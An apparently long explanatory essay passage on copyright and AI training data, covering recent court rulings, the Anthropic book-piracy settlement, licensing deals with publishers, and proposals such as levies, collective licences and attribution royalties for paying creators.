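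Bibas sided with the owners in *Ross*. He counted the effect on a possible market for training data, and Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he required Ross to show that no such market could exist. On appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and other groups told the Third Circuit that a market for training licences was already established and that Ross's use undermined it. The appeals court found harm to both the value of the headnotes and their potential markets, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026). That wording could include training licences. But Ross was selling a substitute for Westlaw, which was enough to decide the market-harm factor, so other judges have little reason to treat the case as settling the dispute over licences.

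The rulings by Bibas and the San Francisco judges may be compatible. Bibas found that Ross's use was not transformative, and the concert-poster rule against counting lost fees protects only transformative uses. A judge could follow both by counting lost fees against a company like Ross but not against one like Meta.

The Copyright Office's report was closer to the decision about Texaco. The Office thought lost fees should count against fair use where licences are available or likely to become available, and that there is no market to harm where licensing isn't practical. Creators can say that this approach relies on facts instead of assuming the answer. Publishers have sold access to developers, and a rule that training is free would destroy that market, and developers would then rely on its absence. Developers can reply that companies often pay to avoid a lawsuit, and that such a payment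 doesn't show that anyone was entitled to it.

The developers' reply has some merit, but if paying for licences is evidence of a market, every deal that OpenAI signs with a newspaper makes it harder for OpenAI to defend not paying the next one. A developer that paid nobody would have a stronger defence. The Office's approach also disadvantages creators who are badly organised. Unlike news publishers, who can cite dozens of deals, people who answered questions on a forum have none of their own to cite, so under this test they have lost nothing.

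Both approaches are still somewhat circular, because they require judges to choose who should be paid, which the four fair use factors were supposed to help them decide. Judges who follow Alsup make that choice when they decide how broadly to describe a model's purpose, and those who follow the Copyright Office make it when they decide whether a market created under threat of litigation is a real one.

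### *The New York Times* and the Justice Department

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using millions of its articles to train their models. Its case, which the courts have since combined with others in New York, avoids several weaknesses of the plaintiffs' case in *Kadrey*. The Times filed examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had obtained them with contrived prompts that ordinary users wouldn't try. The Times also sells a product that a chatbot can partly replace, and it has licensed its articles to Amazon for AI uses, so it can show that such licenses have at least one buyer.

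The lawsuit may also produce the evidence about markets that the thirteen authors lacked. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. These could show how often people use the chatbot to read news articles or as a substitute for them.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in its copyright case with The New York Times. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its view of a case it isn't part of. The department told the judge that training shouldn't expose developers to broad liability for infringement, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. It reasoned that training is new and transformative, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*, who also report that the filing took key agencies by surprise. The department also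 said that a victory for the Times could threaten national security and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times*.

The judge doesn't have to follow this advice. National security isn't one of the four factors, though a judge may weigh it as a public benefit. Chhabria accepted that Meta's models would help people create new work, but he rejected the claim that making developers pay would be against the public interest. Developers have mostly signed deals with large publishers, but if training is free, small publishers get nothing from it either, so they would be better off only relative to their larger rivals.

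The Copyright Office's report and the Justice Department's filing, issued sixteen months apart, lean different ways on commercial training. *Ross* came out less than four weeks after the filing, and its treatment of training as an intermediate step doesn't help the department's case. The Times can argue that its articles and ChatGPT's answers both exist to tell people what has happened. OpenAI can argue that it didn't build ChatGPT as a newspaper, and that a model that also writes software and translates recipes is nothing like Ross's search tool.

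### Germany, Britain and the European Union

European Union courts apply specific exceptions to copyright instead of the four factors. One exception, from 2019, lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. A developer that relies on this exception owes no fee. An owner who opts out in the right form might then sell a licence.

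A court in Munich limited this exception in November 2025. GEMA, a society that collects fees for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics. It said the exception might cover analyzing songs during training but didn't cover storing them in the finished model. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for ChatGPT's output.

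A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about images. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training before the ruling because it couldn't show that any of the training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about trademarks, because some generated images included its watermark.

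The two courts were applying different laws to different models. A song lyric is short and appears on many websites, so a model is more likely to memorise it than a stock photograph. Both were first rulings that higher courts could overturn. In 2025 a Hungarian court sent the EU's Court of Justice questions about Google's chatbot and a news publisher's articles, including whether training counts as copying and whether the exception covers it. The Court of Justice's answers bind national courts across the EU.

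The London case also shows a problem with relying on the courts to decide what developers owe. Because copyright is national, a British photographer's claim about training can depend on where the developer rented its computers, though that seems irrelevant to what the developer owes her in fairness.

### Expression, facts and style

American and European courts agree that copyright protects expression, such as the particular words of an article or lines of a drawing, but not facts, ideas, methods or style. Chhabria noted that Llama could imitate certain styles of writing, but that style can't be copyrighted.

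Copyright doesn't reward effort either. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that a publisher was free to copy a telephone company's listings of its customers' names and numbers, because arranging names in alphabetical order takes work but no originality. On that reasoning, the 12.5 billion hours spent writing the hypothetical corpus can't establish a claim in copyright, even if they might support a strong one in fairness.

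The "last 5%" argument covers much more than expression. A forum answer is useful to a model mainly because it is correct, and an encyclopaedia mainly because somebody checked it. The model also learns how to structure an argument from thousands of essays and how to shade a face from thousands of portraits. Creators spent years learning to do these things, and they are probably a large part of what developers want from their work, but copyright lets anyone copy them as long as they don't copy the expression.

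Developers copy whole texts because that is the only practical way to collect the facts and skill in them. An owner's legal case depends on that copying, even when the complaint is about something else. An illustrator whose clients now order pictures "in her style" from an image generator can sue if she owns the copyright in drawings that the developer copied. If she sold the copyright to a magazine, the magazine can sue instead, even though the style is hers.

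## What contributions have been worth in judgments, settlements and licences

A judge who rules for a creator still has to decide how much the defendant must pay. Long before AI, judges in disputes over timber, patents and films had to choose a figure even when nobody could say exactly who had produced what. Developers and rightholders have since agreed on other figures in settlements and licences.

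### Timber and barrel hoops

In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), Justice Thomas Cooley of the Michigan Supreme Court had to decide who should keep 158,000 barrel hoops. George Wetherbee had made them from ash trees he cut down in Michigan, and the owners of the land had sued to take the hoops. By Wetherbee's account, the standing timber was worth $25 and the hoops nearly $700.

Wetherbee said he had bought the timber in good faith from a man whom the local land records showed as a part-owner, without knowing that the man had already sold his interest. Cooley held that someone who honestly takes another person's material and turns it into something different and far more valuable keeps the product and owes the owner only what the material was worth when he took it. If Wetherbee could prove his story, he would keep the $700 hoops and pay about $25. The trial judge had refused to hear his evidence,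 so Cooley ordered a new trial.

Cooley thought relative value mattered more than whether anyone could still recognise the wood. A plank might be easy to trace into a church organ, but nobody would give the organ to the plank's owner, because the organ might be worth a thousand times as much. He wrote that the value of the labour had "swallowed up" the value of the material.

The timber was worth less than 4 percent of the hoops' value, whereas the "last 5%" argument credits creators with most of the value. Whether the comparison favours AI developers depends on how a judge would price the text. At the hypothetical replacement cost of $48 billion, the text would be worth far more than a developer's $2.5 billion of work. But Cooley valued the trees at what they would have sold for, not at what it would cost to grow them again, and most text had no selling price as training data when developers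 copied it.

The landowners in Wetherbee's case had also lost their trees, while creators still have their texts, so a rule that pays for lost material might give creators nothing. But a developer that knowingly used a pirate library can't claim, as Wetherbee could, to have taken the material innocently. Cooley discussed a New York case in which a man wilfully took someone else's corn and made it into whisky, and the court gave the whisky to the corn's owner. Cooley left open whether that was right. It is hard to imagine how a court could do the same with a model trained on the work of hundreds of thousands of authors.

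### A fifth of a film's profits

In copyright cases, judges can divide the profits between the two sides. The leading example is about *Letty Lynton*, a 1932 MGM film in which a woman kills her lover. The plot came from an 1857 Scottish murder trial, which anyone could use, and MGM had bought the film rights to a novel about it. MGM had also tried to buy a play on the same subject, *Dishonored Lady*, for $30,000. When the negotiations failed, it copied from the play anyway.

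Learned Hand's remark about plagiarists, quoted in the previous section, comes from an earlier stage of this case. MGM's own work could not excuse the copying, but it reduced what the studio had to pay. The trial judge awarded the playwrights the film's entire net profit of $587,604 because he thought precedent required it, although he believed the play could justify 25 percent at most. The appeals court reduced the award to one-fifth, or about $117,500, and the US Supreme Court upheld that figure in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp* (1940). The Court reasoned that the law was meant to compensate owners, not to punish even a deliberate plagiarist by taking profits that did not come from the copied work.

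MGM's expert witnesses estimated that the play accounted for 5 to 12 percent of the film's receipts, except for one who thought it had contributed nothing. Most of them seemed to regard 10 percent as the limit. The playwrights offered no evidence in reply. The appeals judges did not fully trust these opinions, and they chose a fifth of net profits because they wanted an award "which by no possibility shall be too small". Those opinions concerned receipts rather than profits, so the fifth was not simply double the experts' 10 percent.

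The judges could not directly measure how much the play had added to the film's ticket sales, so they relied on people who knew the business, who said that audiences came mostly for the stars. Cinemas had booked the film under its leading actress's name before it had a title. The one-fifth share was a rough estimate plus a generous allowance for error.

The appeals court also let MGM take credit only for things it had "bought and paid for", such as actors, scenery and directors, not for its reputation. Taken literally, this rule would let an AI developer take credit for its chips and engineers but not for Wikipedia, which cost it nothing, even if the person suing had never edited Wikipedia.

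### Dividing a model's profits

The current US copyright statute lets an owner recover their losses plus any of the infringer's profits "attributable to the infringement". The owner must prove only the infringer's revenue, which courts generally take to mean revenue with some connection to the copying. The infringer must then prove its costs and show which profits came from other sources. If training a model on someone's book were infringement, the developer would have to separate the book's contribution to its profits from everything else.

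AI developers may have no profits to divide, even though the "last 5%" argument is usually about companies that earn enormous sums. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 despite $17 billion of revenue. If a court awarded creators a fifth of the profits, as in *Sheldon*, they could receive nothing.

Suppose instead that a model has made a profit of $1 billion and that its developer copied a million books unlawfully. If a court credited the books together with a fifth of the profit, their share would be $200 million, or $200 per book.

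An author who sued alone might get a very different result. Meta's expert said that one book changed benchmark results by less than 0.06 percent. That percentage of a $1 billion profit is $600,000, and a judge who wanted to be sure the award wasn't too small might choose a figure near that limit. If all million authors won on the same basis, they would be owed about $600 billion, or 600 times the profit. Benchmark scores aren't profits, so no court should make this calculation, but it shows why a generous allowance for doubt that works for one play doesn't work for a million books.

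Older cases were harsher on infringers who could not separate the profit due to copied material from the rest. In 1888 the Supreme Court made a publisher give up its entire profit from copying volumes of court decisions. The volumes contained a reporter's copyrighted notes and judges' opinions, which nobody owned, and the publisher had mixed the two too thoroughly to separate the profit from each. Training a model mixes sources even more thoroughly, but a million authors can't each receive the entire profit.

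The Court in *Sheldon* also quoted a test from patent law, which measures an infringer's profit from an invention as the extra it gained compared with using suitable alternatives that were freely available at the time. For a model, those alternatives would include openly licensed text. If such text would have produced almost as profitable a model, the copied books added little profit. This test is better than subtracting the books without replacing them, though the published experiments with openly licensed text used only small models.

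Most authors who could choose would probably claim statutory damages rather than a share of profits. These are a sum that the court sets within limits fixed by law, and an owner can claim them if the work was registered in time. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum is $150,000 for wilful infringement. In the example above, even the minimum is almost four times a book's $200 share of the profit. Statutory damages don't depend on how much a book improved the model, and they explain much of the largest payment so far.

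### The *Bartz* settlement

In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works, and by April 2026 authors and publishers had filed claims for 440,490 of them, or 91.3 percent.

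Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns authors about bad deals and scams, cites the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that the fund has about $1.378 billion left after lawyers' fees and other costs, or $3,127 for each claimed work. The judge left more in the fund by cutting the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they had requested.

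The settlement paid for pirated copies, not for training. Judge Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use, so only the piracy claims were going to trial. A book qualified if it was in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded, whether or not the company ever trained a model on it. Anthropic also stated that it had not used any part of those collections to train a commercially released model. News reports have often missed the distinction between piracy and training. Fortune (2026), for example, described the money as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude.

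Authors and publishers gave up their claims about Anthropic's past copying, including copying for training, though Alsup had already rejected the training claims. They kept any claims about what Claude writes and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. One objector had asked that it delete models too, but it doesn't have to.

To qualify, a book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. These conditions excluded many pirated books. One author complained that her first publisher had failed to register three of her books, so she lost the payments for them, and that it would take half the money for the two it had registered.

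The settlement payment per title is 18 times the $171 that Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for typing an 80,000-word novel. At the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s actual cost of about 80 cents a word, the novel would cost $64,000, or 20 times the settlement payment. These comparisons only show the size of the payment, because the settlement was not meant to cover the cost of writing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California justified the payment by comparing it with the statutory minimum of $750, which is about a quarter as much.

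Anthropic would have owed $362 million if a jury had awarded that minimum for every work on the list, and $72 billion if it had awarded the maximum. Either side could have done much worse at trial, and the settlement reflects that risk. The judge noted that a multibillion-dollar verdict might not have survived an appeal.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equalled about four months of its 2025 revenue, but only about eight days of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The books' contribution to its models did not change over that period.

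### How authors and publishers divide the money

For most trade and university press books, the author and the publisher each get half of the payment by default. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reports that the split is optional because the lawyers could not review every publishing contract. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, says that authors get the whole payment if they published the book themselves or have recovered their rights from the publisher.

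The Anthropic settlement pays rights owners, and it divides payments for educational books according to each book's contract. Authors Alliance's *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025) warned that some academic authors had signed away all their rights and might get nothing, while the publisher took the full payment.

Writer Beware calculated that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, would receive about $21 million at $1,500 a title. Its authors would together receive the same amount. The division seems lopsided because one company collects half of thousands of payments while each author usually gets half of only a few, though the publisher also paid for editing, printing and marketing, and an equal split is more generous than the royalty most authors get on a book sale. One author commented on Writer Beware's post that their publisher hadn't written a word and had already earned back its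 advances.

Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who brought the case, expects around $3,100 for each of two books. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, he says he is proud of having taken on Anthropic but is "much poorer for this settlement" because he turned down work during the case. Andrea Bartz, whose name is on the lawsuit, objects that developers are using AI to try to put authors out of a job, which a payment for old downloads doesn't prevent.

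Laura Pritchett, a novelist with four titles on the list, rejected the idea that any price would be right. She told Colorado Public Radio (*Many authors offered $3K from massive copyright settlement*, 2025) that even $10,000 would not make her feel good about her work being used to train what she considers a dangerous creation. Her objection is about consent, like that of the journalist who did not want a 23-cent cheque.

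Still, people made claims for more than nine-tenths of the works, and only 350 valid requests to leave the settlement, covering 1,802 works, arrived on time. About 100 authors and publishers who left have filed their own lawsuits. Authors who accepted $3,127 may not have thought it fair, since the alternative was usually an expensive lawsuit or nothing.

Two groups of lawyers and one author appealed in August 2026. Despite the appeals, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, which would cover about 70 percent of each award. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund.

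### What developers pay for licences

Licences are closer to a price for training, because both sides agree to the use beforehand. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected 24 deals from 2020 to 2025, using public announcements, company filings and press reports. The table lists some of them.

| Seller | Buyer | Date | Reported price | Do the creators get a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book | Yes, half |
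| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years | No |
| Dotdash Meredith (magazines) | OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | No |
| *Le Monde* | OpenAI and Perplexity | May 2025 | Undisclosed | Yes, 25% of revenue to journalists |
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | No |
| Wiley (academic publishing) | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity | 2024 | $23 million | No |
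| Shutterstock (stock images) | Several developers | 2021–2024 | $25–30 million a deal | Partly, through a royalty fund |
| Freepik (stock images) | Several developers | 2024 | 2–4 cents an image | No |
| Independent video makers | Runway and Pika Labs | 2023–2024 | About $1–4 a minute | Yes |

HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft covered non-fiction and limited how much of a book the model could reproduce word for word. An author who agreed would get $2,500. The historian Dan Cohen writes that one university press expects to pay him less than $100 for the use of a book in AI training, and that another publisher has estimated $25 a title for the year. HarperCollins's authors get at least 25 times as much, though their books are unlikely to be 25 times as useful to a model.

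Meta once considered a budget of up to $100 million, but abandoned it. If it had spent the full amount on the two million books it downloaded in 2022, it would have paid $50 a book. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, they would have cost $10 billion.

By Oderinwale and Kazlauskas' count, only 7 of the 24 deals pay the people who made the material. This is consistent with the larger collection of 73 deals, but the count slightly overstates how certain the exclusion is. At least six of the other 17 deals have entries such as "unclear", "partial" or "not applicable", and the list includes free public datasets and takeovers of whole companies. Even so, in the biggest text licences, the money went to the company that held the collection. *Le Monde*'s journalists got their quarter because their union was strong enough to ask for it.

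Reddit's users had no union. If 100 million people had written the posts and Reddit divided the $60 million a year it received from Google among them, each would get 60 cents a year. Making the payments might cost more than they were worth, but that isn't a reason for Reddit to keep the money.

Licences for books still seemed uncommon in 2026. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told NPR that deals were "still rare" because the big AI companies were all in court over training. NPR also mentions Perplexity's agreements with the *Los Angeles Times* and *Le Monde*, and Created by Humans, an online marketplace where authors can offer their work.

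### Is there a market for training licences?

In *Kadrey*, Meta argued that licensing books would cost more to arrange than the books were worth, and the authors replied that publishers could license many together. Microsoft's deal with HarperCollins supports the authors' reply, because Microsoft paid thousands of dollars per title and the publisher made the arrangements. Meta could answer that one deal for non-fiction doesn't show that there is a market for all books. Meta's argument about the cost of making deals seems sound for a blogger or a forum poster, but much weaker for a large publisher.

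Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe two further obstacles. A developer can't tell how good a dataset is without examining it, but once it has the data it can copy it, so the seller has to ask for money before the developer knows what it is getting. The developer also can't easily check whether the seller has the right to license everything in the collection. Economists call the result a market for lemons, after the slang for bad used cars. When buyers can't tell good from bad, they won't pay a good price, and the owners of the best goods stop selling.

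The authors' economist, Daniel Spulber, applied the same idea to the market for books. In *Expert Report of Daniel F. Spulber* (2025), the lemons are machine-written books that readers can't identify before buying. Spulber argues that these books would take sales from human authors, damage the reputations of writers whose names appear on imitations, and force authors to spend more on advertising. He cites a claim by the European Writers' Council that at times 80 of the 100 bestsellers in Amazon's Kindle self-publishing programme were AI editions, with automated accounts pretending to read them.

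These examples come mostly from press reports and writers' organisations and don't show which model wrote the books, so they are weak evidence that Llama reduced the thirteen authors' sales. Chhabria found that the authors had not proved such a loss. But a court can compensate a novelist who does prove lost book sales, even if no developer has ever bought a licence to train on a novel.

The number of licences sold so far also can't show how large the market would be if developers needed permission, because publishers and agents would then have more reason to set up ways to sell licences.

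### What the prices measure

Developers are partly paying for protection from lawsuits. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a court will hold it liable for copying a book. Avoiding that risk is worth $75 if it expects to pay the $750 minimum, or $15,000 if it expects to pay the $150,000 maximum. The book could therefore sell for either amount even if it added nothing to the model. A final ruling that training is fair use would reduce both figures to zero without making the book any less useful.

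Other payments are for fresh material. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for a continuing feed of posts, which it can use for search as well as training. Many of Reddit's older posts were already in collections of web text, so the payment is a poor measure of what those posts added to earlier models. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI covers current articles and their display to users, as well as an archive for training. Part of the $250 million is credit for OpenAI's services, which costs OpenAI less than cash. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that such credits can tie a publisher to the developer, because switching is expensive once the publisher has built its products on them.

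Bargaining power explains much of the rest. News Corp can sue, block crawlers and withhold future articles. Someone who answered forum questions in 2012 can do none of these things, and the forum can sell the answers without asking them. So creators may be paid little or nothing because they were easy to ignore, not because their work was of little use. A high price can also mislead, since a publisher with good lawyers might get more than a fair share.

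A freely agreed price need not match a share of the eventual profit. MGM could have bought the rights to *Dishonored Lady* for $30,000, but the courts later valued the play's contribution at almost four times that amount. The appeals court refused to treat the $30,000 as a measure of the play's value, partly because the two sides had never completed the deal. If they had, the playwrights would have kept the $30,000 even if the film had lost money, whereas a share of the profits would have given them nothing. A HarperCollins author who takes a flat $2,500 makes a similar choice, and gets no more from that licence even if the model turns out to be worth billions.

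## Proposals to pay creators and what they would change

Licence fees have mostly gone to the owners of large collections, and Anthropic's settlement paid for piracy. Paying other creators would probably take a new law or a new organisation. The main proposals differ in what developers would pay for and whether a creator could refuse.

| Scheme | What developers would pay | Who would receive it | Could a creator refuse? |
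|---|---|---|---|
| Individual permission | A price agreed for each work or catalogue | Owners who make a deal | Yes |
| Collective licence | One price for many owners' works | Owners whom a collecting society represents | Depends on the licence |
| Payment by attribution | A royalty that follows each catalogue's estimated effect on a model's output | Owners of those catalogues | Yes |
| Levy | A percentage of revenue | Whoever the law names | Depends on the law |
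| Payment for losses | A creator's lost profits | Creators who prove a large enough loss | No |

### Individual permission

In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a new exclusive right to license AI training, which they call a "learnright". RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* explains that copyright arises automatically, but a learnright would cover only registered works. Developers would need permission to train on any registered work, and could use the register to find out whom to ask.

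The new right would not restrict human learning. The engineer who learned Rust from a blog post would still owe nothing, while an AI developer would need permission to train on the same post if the blogger had registered it. In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) defend this difference by arguing that the old rule took the limits of human learning for granted.

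A learnright would most help creators who object that nobody asked their permission. The journalist who didn't want a cheque for 23 cents could refuse to let developers use the work. The right would do less for creators who want money. Pasquale and colleagues expect markets to produce fair and reasonable payments because AI can learn from so many sources that no one owner could demand a fortune. That abundance of sources would also keep most owners from demanding much.

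The right would belong to copyright holders, so an illustrator who had sold the copyright in her drawings to a magazine would have nothing to register. Registration is easy for a publisher that already keeps a list of 14,000 titles, but much harder for someone with thousands of forum answers, each worth perhaps a fraction of a cent.

Each deal also costs money to arrange. If each contract took $100 of staff time and legal checks, deals with a million owners would cost $100 million before any owner was paid. Anthropic takes in more than that in a day, but that sum is about 70 percent of what MiniMax spent in a year on computing for research and development.

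### Bargaining with a powerful buyer

Individual rights might fail even if contracts cost nothing. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) mathematically model an AI company that sets its prices and creators who then decide how much effort to put into their work. Because creators have few other buyers, the company can pay them less than their work is worth, so they put in too little effort.

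Suppose each unit of quality in a writer's work is worth $100 to a developer, and each extra unit takes more effort than the last, so that a price of *p* dollars a unit persuades the writer to supply *p* units. Their combined gain would be highest at 100 units. But the developer's profit is (100 − *p*) × *p*, which is highest at a price of $50, so the writer supplies only 50 units. If the developer can take the work for free, the price is zero and the writer's only remaining incentive to write well is what readers pay.

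Using a mathematical model rather than market data, Dai and colleagues predict that both free use and strong individual rights weaken the incentive to create. They also predict an "originality penalty", in which the AI company underpays unusual work even more than ordinary work because it prefers text that is representative of what people write. In a version of the mathematical model that runs over time, people rely on a good AI model when they write, so their writing becomes more alike, and the next AI model trained on that writing is worse.

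The proposed remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for all creators at once. In the simple example, it could insist that the developer's payment rise by the full $100 for every extra unit of quality, and use a separate fixed sum to divide the gain between the two sides. It would pay creators according to what each one adds, using weights related to the Shapley value.

Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows what each creator contributes and acts faithfully for all of them. They describe the idea as a benchmark, not a definitive policy. Current data attribution methods are far from being able to determine what each creator contributes.

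### Collective licences

Collecting societies already bargain for many owners at once. Each society sells one licence that covers all its members' works and passes the fees on to them. In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) call such societies "uniquely equipped" to help owners earn money from AI. Their publisher, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells collective licences itself.

A voluntary licence covers only a collecting society's members, so a developer that buys one still needs permission from everybody else. An extended licence also covers owners who haven't joined, unless they opt out. Letting a society license non-members' work is easier to defend for novelists in one country than for bloggers in fifty countries. With a statutory licence, the law permits the use and requires payment, which closes the gaps in coverage but usually takes away owners' right to refuse. Wolters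 Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* considers all three and finds significant structural limitations in each.

The two sides also need a way to agree on a price. A text from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, calls for compulsory final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Suppose a society asks for $100 million and a developer offers $10 million. An arbitrator who thinks $40 million is fair will choose the developer's figure because it is closer. The society would have won by asking for $60 million, so the rule encourages both sides to name reasonable figures.

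Dividing the money is harder, because nobody can count how often a model draws on a novel the way a collecting society counts how often radio stations play a song. The society would have to use a substitute such as sales, which favour writers who are already successful, or length, which favours wordy writers.

### Payment by attribution

A scheme that paid each creator for their measured effect on a model would come closest to steps 2 and 3 of the argument. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) design one for music generators in *What's a Credit Worth?* An AI service would pay each creator (for example, a singer or a record label) a fixed fee plus a royalty. The royalty would be a percentage of the revenue that an attribution method credits to the creator's whole catalogue.

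The percentage depends on how reliable the attribution score is and how much the creator dislikes risk:

royalty rate = *I* / *α*, kept between 0 and 1

*I* is the score's "informativeness", or how much a catalogue's true contribution rises, on average, when its score rises by one unit. If the score's errors are random, *I* ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. *α* is larger for creators who prefer a steady income to a gamble. For a creator whose *α* is 2, the royalty rate is 50 percent with a perfect score. If random error varies as much as the true contributions do, *I* is one-half and the rate is 25 percent. With a useless score, the creator gets only the fixed fee.

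Zhang and colleagues tested several attribution methods by removing one catalogue at a time from a music model's training data and comparing the actual effect with each method's score. Across 22 catalogues of openly licensed recordings, the scores were so noisy that a fixed fee was best for nearly every creator. One method's scores pointed in the wrong direction for 6 of the 22 catalogues, and another's did so for 3. Two methods could also rank the creators similarly but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude, which would greatly change the payments. Tests on 100 catalogues of written melodies and harmonies also favoured fixed fees.

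Better scores wouldn't necessarily lead to royalties. In this model, a service that cares only about profit always offers a fixed fee, because a royalty makes the creator's income uncertain and the service has to pay extra to compensate. The formula applies only if the service or a regulator also wants payments to follow contributions. It therefore assumes that creators should receive a share of what they add, which the "last 5%" argument has to establish.

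### Levies

A levy is a charge set by law and paid into a fund, so it doesn't require negotiations or attribution scores. In *Consent and Compensation*, Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose combining a levy with an opt-out. Owners who object could have their works removed, and developers would pay the levy to owners whose works they used without a licence.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) gives a more detailed plan for the European Union. Any company that sold access to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from those sales into a fund. It would owe this wherever it had trained the model, so it couldn't avoid the payment by training abroad. The larger part of the fund would go to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries,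 archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

In return, owners would lose the right to opt out of training on publicly available work, though they could still put it behind a paywall and license it separately. That may suit a newspaper, but an illustrator usually needs potential clients to see her portfolio, so she would have to either accept the levy or hide her work from them.

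Mistral, a French developer, called for a European content levy earlier in 2026, and Open Future consulted it about this plan. Mistral would have to pay the levy itself, but the levy would replace the risk of lawsuits with a predictable cost, and Mistral's larger American competitors would have to pay it too.

Open Future leaves several questions unsettled, including how large each share should be, how to treat open models, and what unit of use to charge for when a company doesn't sell access to its model directly. A search engine that writes summaries with its own model might be an example of the last case.

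### Dividing 5 percent of revenue

Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. A 5 percent levy would cost it $3.4 billion a year, more than twice the *Bartz* settlement. The table shows what each person would receive if that sum, or the proceeds of a lower or higher rate, were divided equally among different numbers of people.

| Who is eligible | 1 percent levy | 5 percent levy | 7 percent levy |
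|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion web authors | $0.68 | $3.40 | $4.76 |
| 10 million web authors | $68 | $340 | $476 |
| 1 million professional creators | $680 | $3,400 | $4,760 |

Raising the levy from 5 to 7 percent increases every payment by 40 percent. Paying a million professionals instead of a billion web authors multiplies each payment by 1,000. A novelist would get over 140 times as much from a 1 percent levy shared among professionals as from a 7 percent levy shared among everyone who has written online. Other developers would also pay, which would raise every payment but wouldn't change the effect of eligibility.

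If each person were paid $3.40, the cost of finding them and sending the money might use up most of the payment. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* argues that because the sums would be so small, they would go in bulk to collecting societies or corporate intermediaries, and creators would gain little. This objection is convincing if the money is split among a billion web authors, but not if it is split among a million professionals.

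However, paying only professionals would exclude unpaid forum posters, whom step 1 of the argument fits best.

How much a levy raises also depends on which revenue it covers. Open Future's levy would apply only to EU revenue. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, which is only a guess, a 5 percent levy would raise $680 million, or $680 each for a million creators.

A levy applies to revenue, so a developer has to pay it even when it loses money. Under profit sharing, creators would get nothing in that case. Anthropic would have owed $850 million for the third quarter, which would have increased its operating loss from $567 million to about $1.4 billion.

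The 5 percent in this calculation is a tax rate that a legislature might choose. It is unrelated to the 5 percent in the "last 5%" argument, which, read literally, would give creators 95 percent of the return.

### Payment for proven losses

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposes paying creators for what they lose instead of what they contribute. He makes the proposal in his October essay, "Permission to Learn", which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Involuntary Credit*. Developers could train on whatever they liked without asking. Creators whose losses passed a threshold could claim the difference between what they would have earned if the AI had never existed and what they actually earn.

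If the threshold were $10,000, the romance novelist whose income falls from $50,000 to $35,000 could claim her full $15,000 loss. A colleague who had lost $9,000 would get nothing, and neither would the poet who had made $20 from poetry, however useful the poems were to the model.

The novelist might receive less from a copyright judge than under Gans's measure. A judge might count only the $5,000 she lost because of copying without permission. Gans compares her income with what it would be if no such AI existed, so she would receive all $15,000.

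Gans (2026) analyses a scheme of this kind in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* and finds that it can produce higher expected social welfare than either full copyright or none. Developers get all the data they want, and creators keep writing because they expect compensation for their losses. Gans writes in a summary for the Rotman School of Management that creators are "effectively insured against loss", provided the losses aren't large enough to bankrupt the AI company.

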